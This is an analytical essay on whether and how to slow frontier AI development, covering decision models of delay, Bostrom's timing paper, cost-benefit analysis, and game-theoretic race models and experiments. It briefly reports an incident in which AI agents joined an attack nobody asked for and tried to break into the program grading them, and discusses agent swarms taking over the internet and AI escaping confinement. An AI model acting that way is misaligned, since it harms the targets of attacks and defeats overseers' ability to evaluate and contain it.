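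The authority therefore has to compare the lives lost through delay with those lost through extinction. Extinction would kill far more people and end everyone's ability to correct the mistake, while delay leaves the authority free to proceed next year. This supports some delay, though as many lives are lost in a year when people learn nothing as in a year when they learn a great deal.

### Whether the time would teach anything

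When campaigners called for a pause in AI development in 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought the idea made little sense. He has since changed his mind, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he proposes a three-step plan to slow frontier development without halting it.

He says the value of slowing down always depended on how people would use the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so he thinks researchers would have learned little by slowing down to study whether those models would do what their developers intended. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models go wrong in ways that researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

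In terms of the example, Amodei claims that a pause in 2023 would have been worth close to 57 and one in 2026 much closer to 87. The Hugging Face incident supports him on the second point. Researchers can now examine how agents came to cooperate in an attack nobody had asked for, and why they tried to break into the program grading them. Researchers had nothing comparable to study in 2023.

His dismissal of the earlier pause is less convincing. He says himself that slower progress would give society time to deliberate about how to use AI, and people could have used that time in 2023 too. His company was also building models then, so he had a stake in whether development paused.

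Current models may also be too different from later, dangerous systems for lessons about one to apply to the other. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. If dangerous systems are that close, they will probably resemble current ones, so what researchers learn now should carry over, but the authority would have little time to learn it. The authority would have more time if dangerous systems are further off, but the lessons would be less likely to apply.

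The most informative experiments may need the dangerous system itself. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists an argument people give against slowing down, that safety work probably goes best just before someone builds the risky system, so it might be best to get as close to danger as possible before stopping. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes an Oxford project that set out to supplement or replace the precautionary principle, partly because the principle calls for deeper investigation of scientific uncertainty. In fields such as research that makes viruses more dangerous, that investigation could itself cause a catastrophe.

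In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models the best time to launch artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He expects moderate safety progress before anyone has AGI. Once it exists, researchers can test it in confinement and use it to speed up their work. He expects progress then to be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, moderate for several years and very slow after that. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it.

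This policy depends on keeping the system confined before launch. In Bostrom's model, the catastrophe comes from launching the system, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested.

Suppose the authority builds the system and studies it in confinement, and always learns whether it is controllable if confinement holds. Let *e* be the chance that an uncontrollable system escapes during the study, causing the full catastrophe. At a 3 per cent chance that AI is uncontrollable, the study is worth 87 − 30*e*. This beats an immediate launch unless confinement fails more than two times in three, so even fairly weak confinement favours studying first. At a 10 per cent chance, the authority would hold back if it could not run the study, and holding back is worth 54. The study is worth 80 − 100*e*, so it is better only if *e* is below 26 per cent. An authority that thinks AI is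 more likely to be uncontrollable therefore needs better confinement to justify the study. It can start by testing the confinement on weaker systems.

### What delay costs

The philosopher Max More answered the precautionary principle with a "proactionary principle", under which people should protect the freedom to experiment, judge risks by available science rather than popular fears, and count the opportunities a restriction would forgo. Much of this is compatible with precaution, since the European Commission also requires proportionate measures and an examination of costs. The main disagreement is about the burden of proof, which More puts on whoever proposes the restriction. That is reasonable when an experiment can fail without lasting harm, but much less so when failure might kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

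Bostrom compares AI development to a dangerous operation that a patient with severe heart disease is considering, and he rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. He quantifies the harm of delay using the number of people who die every day, about 170,000. He thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, which is the life expectancy of someone who kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, a launch raises life expectancy when

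(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97 per cent. Much of this result comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the same calculation would put the limit at 33 per cent.

Because life expectancy is an average, it can also obscure the risk people would be accepting. It rises from 40 years to 56 even with a 96 per cent chance that everyone dies at once. Bostrom recognises that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years, and his later models include risk aversion, which lengthens the best delay.

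In these models, the authority also chooses when to launch. The best delay is usually less than ten years, and it is longest when the initial risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily. A long wait is unnecessary if safety improves very fast and achieves little if safety hardly improves. The best delay is longer for people who care less about the distant future, unless they expect life after AGI to be much better than life now. The old and the sick have the most to lose from waiting, so giving priority to the worst off shortens the best delay.

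The basic trade-off fits in one formula. Assume that all that matters is surviving to a successful launch. Let *m* be the yearly risk of dying from other causes first, and *P* the chance that a launch today ends in catastrophe. Another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers *P* by more than about

*m*(1 − *P*).

The table shows what this means if *P* is 20 per cent.

| Whose survival counts | Yearly risk from other causes | Fall in AI risk that justifies another year |
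|---|---|---|
| People alive now, with Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 2 percentage points |
| People alive now, with today's death rate | 0.75% | 0.6 points |
| Humanity as a whole, with Carlsmith's estimate | 0.1% | 0.08 points |

The first two rows differ because Bostrom turns a remaining life of 40 years into a constant risk of death of one in 40, or 2.5 per cent, each year. The actual rate is about 0.75 per cent, or 60 million of the world's 8 billion people. Death rates rise as people age, so his figure is a fair simplification over several decades, but it overstates the death rate in the first few years of delay by a factor of about three.

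The choice of whose interests count makes a larger difference. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only people alive now. He says in a LessWrong discussion of the paper that this is not the position he would endorse all things considered, though it may be one part of a better view. In his introduction to the paper on another site, he explains that he had planned a companion analysis of how to minimise the risk to humanity's survival, but left it out because the text was already long. He had shown in 2003 that if future generations count, even very long delays can be best in theory when they lower that risk.

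In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström condemns Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That description fits Bostrom's advice about the period before AGI, part of which Bostrom would often shorten, but he usually recommends a pause once AGI exists. The paper is better evidence against a permanent ban than against delay.

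### Cost-benefit analysis as the alternative

An authority that compares losses in this way may seem to need cost-benefit analysis rather than precaution. Alasdair Phillips-Robins argues for this approach in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Institute for Law & AI, 2022). He proposes that American federal agencies quantify the costs and benefits of policies on catastrophic risks, as they already do for ordinary regulations.

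Like Friedman, he argues that anyone who has to choose acts on some implied probability, so he considers deep uncertainty an incoherent idea in practical policymaking. He also thinks precaution requires numbers. If it applies only above some threshold of plausibility, officials need probabilities to set the threshold, and they might as well use those probabilities to compare costs and benefits.

The authority cannot avoid choosing, but its choice may imply much less than a precise estimate of *c*. If it waits because it expects to learn the truth, it is assuming only that *c* is between 1 and 75 per cent. The less it expects to learn, the more precise its estimate has to be, and a precise estimate is hard to make under deep uncertainty.

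Cost-benefit analysis can also support delay, despite its reputation for favouring new technology. Phillips-Robins cites the judge Richard Posner's estimate that human extinction would cost at least $600 trillion, which gives a 3 per cent chance of extinction an expected cost of at least $18 trillion. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* compares the danger of launching AI with the other dangers humanity faces while it waits, and finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. It also finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk than that, which is a reason not to let a developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

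The calculation becomes unreliable when the possible loss is extreme. Under certain assumptions about risk aversion and fat tails, Weitzman showed that the expected loss from a catastrophe is infinite, so society should spend nearly everything it has to prevent one. Analysts can avoid this by capping the loss, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap. Very small probabilities can also dominate the result. Some scientists once suggested that a particle accelerator had a tiny chance of destroying the Earth. If human survival were valued highly enough, that suggestion alone would have been reason to ban accelerators.

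Phillips-Robins therefore wants agencies to begin with a numerical estimate and then support it with a plausible case in words. Hopster similarly asks for good grounds to take a threat seriously before anyone acts on it, but an agency that follows Phillips-Robins must first produce an estimate, however poor.

For a single authority, a good cost-benefit analysis and a moderate form of precaution will often recommend the same delay. At a 3 per cent risk, an analyst who compared only proceeding with holding back permanently would recommend proceeding, by 67 to 58.2, but including the option of waiting for a good test would change the recommendation to waiting.

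### Carlsmith's case for building the brakes

All these calculations assume that the authority can act on what it learns. If it waits and discovers that AI is uncontrollable, but can no longer stop development, perhaps because too much of the economy depends on the next system, the discovery is useless and waiting is worth 57 instead of 87. If the authority could never bring itself to proceed after waiting, even after good news, waiting would be worth about 48.

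Carlsmith calls for "building the brakes", which means giving humanity the ability to restrain AI development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. He says that opponents who admit there are realistic scenarios in which humanity survives only by slowing down are in effect saying "our plan is to die" in those scenarios. An opponent could reply that every policy leaves some scenario in which people die, and that slowing down has drawbacks in all the others. This reply has some force against using the brakes now but much less against building them, because the decision-maker can leave them unused if AI proves safe.

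Carlsmith also asks how much restraint would be worthwhile in an ideal case, where it binds everyone, starts and stops for good reasons, and has no side effects beyond the delay itself. He thinks delay would be worth continuing if AI risk fell by 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year, with the threshold depending on whether one counts the survival of humanity or of individuals. He expects researchers to manage this quite easily for at least the first few years, while the simpler safety problems remain unsolved. He concludes that a wise civilisation would probably hold back superintelligence for several years, but he thinks restraint would be much harder to achieve in the real world.

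His main doubt about delay is that the world could become more dangerous in the meantime, for instance if existing AI helped more people make biological weapons. He also criticises advocates of restraint who think even a 1 per cent risk justifies it, without asking how fast the risk is falling, and those who would lift it only after a formal proof of safety or a near-total consensus. Suppose AI risk has fallen to 1 per cent and further research lowers it by 0.05 percentage points a year, while other dangers pose a 0.1 per cent risk to humanity each year. An authority that kept waiting for a proof would add more risk each year than it removed.

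Carlsmith favours a series of checks rather than a single long pause. A developer would have to meet certain standards before moving to each new level of capability. Researchers would study the systems they already had, with AI doing much of the work, and the authority would revise the standards as it learned more. It could also let developers build narrower systems that posed less danger.

Narrow AI systems could make a longer delay acceptable if they lowered the other risks people face while they wait. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that medicine will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, without AGI. Waiting 50 years to launch AGI would then expose them to a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

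## Why one developer's restraint may barely lower the common risk

All these arguments for delay assume that AI development stops when the decision-maker holds back. A developer with rivals can stop only its own work. Suppose that five developers are building advanced AI, and that each has an independent 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe for everyone. The chance that at least one of them does so is

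1 − 0.96<sup>5</sup> ≈ 18.5 per cent.

If one developer stops, the chance is still

1 − 0.96<sup>4</sup> ≈ 15.1 per cent.

The developer that stops gives up everything it would have earned from advanced AI, yet it still faces more than four-fifths of the original risk. Its rivals get the same 3.4-point reduction in risk without giving up anything. They may also hurry to win its customers, and if that raises each rival's own risk from 4 to 5 per cent, the total returns to 18.5 per cent. If all five developers had continued but each had halved its own risk to 2 per cent, the total would have fallen to 9.6 per cent.

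These figures probably overstate how much one developer's restraint lowers the risk, because the risks are unlikely to be independent. Frontier developers use similar methods, so they may all make the same mistake. In the extreme case, there is a 4 per cent chance that all such systems are uncontrollable and that anyone who builds one will cause a catastrophe. The risk is then 4 per cent whether five developers continue or only one does, so one developer's restraint does not lower it unless all the others stop too.

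One developer's pause therefore cannot meet Steel's condition that the precaution be certain to prevent the catastrophe. The pause may still give time to learn, but the lessons will come too late if a rival has already built the dangerous system.

### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for a market worth 100. Each can hold back or race. If they make the same choice, they get 50 each. If only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. The chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent if both hold back, 8 per cent if one races and 10 per cent if both race. Each developer loses *L* in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. A's expected payoffs are as follows, and B's mirror them.

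| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 50 − 0.01*L* | 10 − 0.08*L* |
| A races | 90 − 0.08*L* | 50 − 0.10*L* |

Both developers prefer joint restraint to a joint race, because they divide the market the same way in either case but face less risk under restraint. Whether A holds back depends on *L* and on what B does.

- If B holds back, racing gains A 40 and adds 7 percentage points to the risk. A does better to hold back if 0.07*L* is more than 40, so *L* must be above about 571.
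- If B races, racing still gains A 40 but adds only 2 points to the risk. A does better to hold back if 0.02*L* is more than 40, so *L* must be above 2,000.

Three values of *L* show what this means for A.

| *L* | Both hold back | A races alone | A holds back alone | Both race | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 47 | 66 | −14 | 20 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1,000 | 40 | 10 | −70 | −50 | Assurance game |
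| 3,000 | 20 | −150 | −230 | −250 | Restraint always pays |

When *L* is 300, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, so they end up with 20 each, though they would have had 47 each if both had held back. If only A holds back, its payoff falls from 20 to −14, while B's rises from 20 to 66. A loses 40 by holding back, and the reduction in risk is worth only 6 to each of them.

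When *L* is 1,000, A prefers to hold back if B does and to race if B races. Joint restraint and a joint race are both stable, so A's choice depends on how much it trusts B. Let *p* be the chance that B holds back. A should hold back if

[0.07*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*)] × *L* > 40,

which means that *p* must be above 40 per cent. If *L* were 600, *p* would have to be above 93 per cent, and if *L* were 1,500, only above 13 per cent.

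Above 2,000, A holds back even if it is sure that B will race. The threshold is high because B's racing alone creates most of the danger. If one racer were as dangerous as two, holding back alone would not be worthwhile, however large the loss.

Competition can even reverse the advice of maximin. The single authority always held back under that rule, because holding back ruled out the catastrophe. In this game a catastrophe is possible whatever A does. The worst outcome of holding back is 10 − *L* and the worst outcome of racing is 50 − *L*, so under maximin A races, no matter how large *L* is. (If a catastrophe also wiped out A's earnings, the two worst outcomes would be equal and the rule would give no advice.)

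### Disagreement about which game it is

Developers who disagree about *L* or about the risks also disagree about which game they are playing. Suppose A puts *L* at 1,000 and B puts it at 300. B will race whatever A does. A would hold back if B did, but it can see that B won't, so it races too. An observer would see both racing and could not tell that one of them would hold back if the other did.

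B again believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma if it accepts that *L* is 1,000 but thinks all the risks are half as large, because its thresholds then double to about 1,143 and 4,000. A company's loss can also differ from the public's. As shareholders, its owners can lose no more than their investment, while everyone else could lose their lives. The same race can therefore be a prisoner's dilemma for the company even though the public would want it to hold back whatever its rivals did.

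Writers on AI disagree in the same way. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the race between states as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state's payoff is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Work on alignment, which is meant to make AI do what its developers intend, slows capability, so each state cuts it to the minimum. But this payoff has no term for a catastrophe, so in effect *L* is zero and no amount of danger could change the result. The paper leaves catastrophe out on the grounds that strategic defeat is an immediate threat while the danger from misaligned AI lies in the future, a justification that is weaker if dangerous systems are close.

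*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the usual case for racing has the form of a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that it gets the payoffs wrong. It argues that racing makes various disasters more likely and rivals more likely to race, and that winning may be worth less than people think. An online essay, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, lets readers enter their own probability of doom, which seems sensible because the conclusion depends so much on that number.

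Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add a difference in strength between two states, with one ahead in the race to superintelligence. A state that pauses takes every precaution and progresses more slowly, while a state that races accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. As the harm from losing control rises relative to the value of winning, the states move from a race that neither will leave, through a situation like the assurance game, to one in which both pause. For some values, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. A model with two equal players and identical payoffs would not show this outcome.

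Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium could come to serve each state's own interest, because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as very harmful. Their evidence, drawn from expert statements, government actions and opinion polls, shows growing alarm, but not whether the leaders who would have to halt development fear a catastrophe more than they fear losing. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

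*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It describes a "suicide region", in which players rationally deploy AI although society would be better off if they did not, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. The paper assumes that the winner takes everything, that the two players are identical and that they cannot influence how fast safety improves. The two-player game suggests how the region can grow, because if a rival is going to run the risk anyway, a larger *L* hurts A almost as much when it holds back as when it races. Whether fear of catastrophe stops a race therefore depends mainly on how much of the danger a player can remove by stopping.

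### How competition wears down safety

Developers can also reduce their precautions without abandoning them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early and influential account of the AI race, models this choice.

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0, for no precautions, and 1, for complete safety.
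3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. Precautions slow a team down, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer of them.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' precautions make no difference.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The number *e* stands for enmity. At 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

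Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is better than letting an equally careful rival win by *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it had a chance of 1/*n* of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at

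*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also analyze the cases where each team knows only its own capability and where every team knows everyone's. When μ = 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the lowest capability to the highest, and their formulas give these chances of disaster.

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's |
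|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger. In a crowded race, each team is less likely to win, so it is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness and has less reason to be careful. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. Then only weak teams take risks, and they seldom beat many rivals.

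Lower enmity always helps. A team that fears disaster far more than defeat has a low *e*, so enmity in this model has roughly the opposite effect to *L* in the two-player game. If five teams know nothing about capabilities and μ is 1, they choose complete safety when *e* is 0.2 or less, meaning that a disaster is at least five times as bad for them as losing to a rival.

A more surprising result is that teams are safest when none of them knows where it stands. A team that knows it is weak has to cut corners to have any chance of winning. If all the teams know where they stand, the leader gives up safety whenever the runner-up is close. Teams without this knowledge can't react in either way.

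If one of five bitter rivals who know nothing drops out, the other four raise their safety level only from 0.2 to 0.25, and the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 75 per cent. Halving everyone's enmity instead would lower it to 60 per cent. These results assume a race in which each team chooses once and cannot wait to see what the others do or respond to it.

### Races in which players can wait and respond

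Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models two states competing for a decisive military or political advantage. Their knowledge of a technology grows over time, partly by luck. In each period, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely to win, but also to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology safely, which gives both states a reason to wait.

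In this model, a laggard can be more dangerous than an equal. If the two states are bitter enemies and the laggard has a fair chance of winning with its cruder technology, it gambles on that technology, and the overall risk falls if the laggard catches up. If the states are moderately hostile or the laggard is too far behind to win, it waits, and the risk rises as it catches up. A pause by the leader helps the laggard catch up, so it could either reduce or increase the danger.

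Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, both states avoid the most powerful version they can build if its chance of causing a disaster is above about 20 per cent, but always use it if the chance is below about 17 per cent. A discovery that lowered the chance from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make disaster more likely overall. Further improvements would reduce the danger. These findings describe the safest stable outcome of each race, so real states could do worse.

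Other models come from evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful behaviour spreads through a population. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by Han and co-authors, teams complete a series of development steps. Following safety procedures makes each step slower and more expensive, but skipping them risks a setback. A follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), includes the chance that others find out about an unsafe team and refuse to adopt its products.

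In the 2019 model, the team that takes a risk bears the setback, so caution protects the team that practises it. If the risk is high enough, a team has reason to be careful even if nobody else is. This fits product recalls and scandals quite well, but not a catastrophe that kills people regardless of how careful they were. The model therefore makes restraint look easier than it would be against the threats that most worry advocates of precaution.

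*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in a race of this general kind. Participants based their choices partly on their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This is only weak evidence about companies or states, because the participants had far less at stake than frontier developers do. But the behaviour of those who fell behind matches what Stafford and colleagues expect from bitter rivals.

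Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change their development speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady pace that the firms cannot influence. If either firm's AI becomes more advanced than safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. This risk is zero before that point and may grow as the gap between AI and safety research widens. A firm's own progress raises its profits, while its rival's progress lowers them by a smaller amount.

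Suppose progress at full speed raises a firm's profits at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1. Suppose also that safety research moves at half that speed. If the hazard beyond the safe point is constant and below 0.5 on the same scale, the firms cannot sustain restraint. If the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, they may race forever or keep pace with safety research. If it is above 1, permanent racing is no longer stable, because even a firm whose rival always races would gain by slowing down for a while.

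These ranges resemble those of the two-player game, except that when the hazard is low, both firms earn more if they both race than if they both show restraint, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. But the firms count only their lost profits, so the race they prefer could still harm the public.

Restraint lasts in this model because each firm can respond to the other. A leader that is not too far beyond the safe point pauses, its rival catches up, and then both advance only as fast as safety research. If firms can hide new systems until release, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices, so restraint is harder to sustain. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a related paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that cannot start again once they stop. There too, rapid detection leaves a firm little to gain by continuing after its rival has stopped.

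Information is therefore helpful in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms interact repeatedly and can use it to detect cheating. It is harmful in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams choose only once and can use it to judge when to cut corners. Frontier developers watch each other's releases and adjust their plans every few months, which is closer to what Fudenberg and Koh assume. But the firms in their model also know exactly where the danger begins, and real developers do not.

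### How much rivals would slow down

The number of firms matters in the newer economic models too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them.

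*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates in more detail what one company's restraint could achieve. In the paper's model, three companies each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. All three lose everything in a catastrophe, and reaching the end early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize.

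| | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One holds back, two respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |

The company that holds back gives up nearly all its capability research. Its rivals slow down somewhat, but the risk falls only 27 per cent as much as it would under a common rule. That reduction is still much larger than the 3.4 points in the five-developer example, partly because there are fewer companies and partly because the rivals also slow down.

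Gan traces the race to two incentives: each company bears only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and it keeps all the commercial advantage. Together, these mean that a racing company accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by 33 times as much as the companies would require if they decided jointly. Extra precautions help less than one might expect, because companies that spend more on safety can take the risk of racing faster.

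The 75 per cent figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents it as an illustration. He also chose the strength of the competition so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research. If the danger of a full-speed race is 25 per cent instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent, so restraint can achieve much less. Each company in the model must choose one level of research for the whole period, which rules out the gradual responses that Fudenberg and Koh study.

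The rivals' response is the least certain part. In Gan's model, when three companies start out level and one slows down slightly, the other two also slow down only if the prize for winning is more than three times what each company keeps whether or not it wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

### What restraint can achieve indirectly

Most of these calculations cover only the race itself. A developer that holds back may also influence rivals by example, give them fewer ideas to copy, and make regulation more likely.

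Setting an example can work if the rival is in an assurance game. When *L* is 1,000, B needs to believe only that A is more than 40 per cent likely to hold back, and a pause that visibly costs A money is better evidence of that than a promise. If B is in a prisoner's dilemma, it will take A's customers and carry on. A does not know which kind of rival it faces, so it matters how much A would lose by finding out. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows down until its rival draws level, finds that the rival keeps racing, and earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had never slowed down. The numbers are illustrative, and a real company might lose much more. Still, a developer can test its rivals' intentions with a short pause before committing to a long one.

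A leading developer also unintentionally helps its competitors, who study its products, read its papers and hire its staff. If the leader of the five developers stops, the other four may have less to copy, progress more slowly and have more time for safety work. Suppose this lowers each one's risk from 4 to 3 per cent. The total risk then falls from 18.5 to 11.5 per cent, about twice the reduction from removing the leader's own risk alone. A developer that is far behind cannot expect this effect, because its rivals have little to copy from it.

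In Gan's model, if every company published its capability discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and self-interest alone would slow them to the pace of the common rule. A developer that withholds its discoveries but continues its research therefore brings back some of the incentive to race. Publishing can help rivals move faster, but it also leaves them less to gain by racing. In practice, companies publish late and keep much secret. What they publish also reaches competitors abroad, whom Gan leaves out.

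Restraint may also change the law. A company that gives up revenue because of a danger it has found is more credible than one that only warns about it, and its example undermines the claim that no company could accept limits. Suppose a binding rule would lower each of the five developers' risk to 1 per cent, for a total of 4.9 per cent. If one developer's withdrawal makes such a rule 10 percentage points more likely, the expected risk falls by about 1 point, in addition to the 3.4 points from the withdrawal itself. For the legal effect to match the direct one, the withdrawal would have to make the rule about 33 points more likely. A market leader with alarming test results might manage that, but a small developer almost certainly could not. Legislators might also listen less to the leader once it has left the frontier.

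## How uncertainty makes agreement on restraint harder

Unlike the players in most of the race models, real developers do not know how much danger each choice creates. This uncertainty is a reason for precaution, but it also makes it harder to agree on restraint. If nobody knows how much restraint is enough, each developer can doubt that its own share matters. And if many developers judge separately whether a step is safe, the most optimistic one's judgment determines whether anyone takes it.

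### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Suppose ten players face a catastrophe in which each would lose 50 points. They can prevent it if together they supply enough units of restraint, where a unit might be a month's delay to a project. Each player can supply up to 15 units and loses 1 point for each unit supplied.

Suppose everyone knows that 100 units are enough. If the other nine players supply 90, the tenth is better off spending 10 on the last 10 units than losing 50. This is an assurance game, because a player who expected the others to supply nothing would supply nothing either.

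Now suppose the threshold may lie anywhere from 50 to 150 units, with every value equally likely. Within that range, each extra unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, which is worth 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 to the player who supplies it and 5 to the group. Since a unit costs 1, nobody supplies it. The players would all prefer to supply 15 units each and remove the risk, but each gains by cutting its own share whatever the others do. Uncertainty has turned the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, although the average threshold is still 100.

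When the threshold is known, the last unit needed to reach it decides the outcome, because catastrophe is certain without it. When the threshold is unknown, that effect is spread across the range of possible thresholds, so each unit within the range is worth the loss from catastrophe divided by the width of the range. In the example, supplying a unit is worthwhile only if the range is no wider than 50, such as from 75 to 125.

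A larger loss would also restore the incentive. If each player lost 200 in the catastrophe, a unit would be worth 2 to its supplier even with the full range, and the players could sustain 150 units, more than the 100 they would supply if they knew the threshold. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar theoretical result by McBride, who found that wider uncertainty raises contributions if the public good is valuable enough and lowers them if it is not.

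Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect. If everyone knows that the threshold is 100 but the loss may be anywhere from 20 to 80, the player who supplies the last 10 units still saves 50 on average and at least 20.

### Experiments with known and unknown thresholds

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) tested whether groups could meet a target that everyone knew. Each group had six students, who started with €40 each and paid into a common account over ten rounds. If the group missed its target of €120, its members risked losing whatever they had kept. Half the groups reached the target when that risk was 90 per cent, but nearly all failed when it was much lower.

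These players could not communicate. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) expected that players who could communicate would nearly always meet a known target but would fail if the threshold was unknown. They had 40 groups of ten students play a game, with ten groups playing each of its four versions.

1. Each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution. Neither was binding.
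2. After seeing all the proposals and pledges, each player bought poker chips for the group, up to ten at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip paid each member of the group €0.05.
3. If the group had bought fewer chips than the threshold, every player lost €15.

With a known threshold of 150 chips, the players had good reason to buy 15 each. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the group did best by buying all 200 chips. But each expensive chip was then worth €2 to the group and only €0.20 to its buyer (€0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the direct payment).

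| What the players did not know | Groups that avoided the loss | Average number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| The size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| The threshold (100 to 200) | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Two of the groups that knew the threshold failed, and in each a single player had bought far fewer chips than pledged. Of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold, 16 bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the best of the other four had a 20 per cent chance.

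When only the threshold was unknown, players also proposed a higher average target, 166 chips against 152 when they knew everything, but then bought about half as many. About 82 per cent of them bought fewer chips than they had pledged, compared with 2 per cent of those who knew everything.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. They calculated that cooperation required a range no wider than the loss divided by the net cost of an expensive chip, which is 15 / (1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. They compared five ranges with the same average, again with ten groups of ten per range.

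| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. When the threshold could lie anywhere from 140 to 160, less than 7 per cent either side of the average, every group suffered the loss. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match those of 2012, so the new evidence comes from the three ranges between them.

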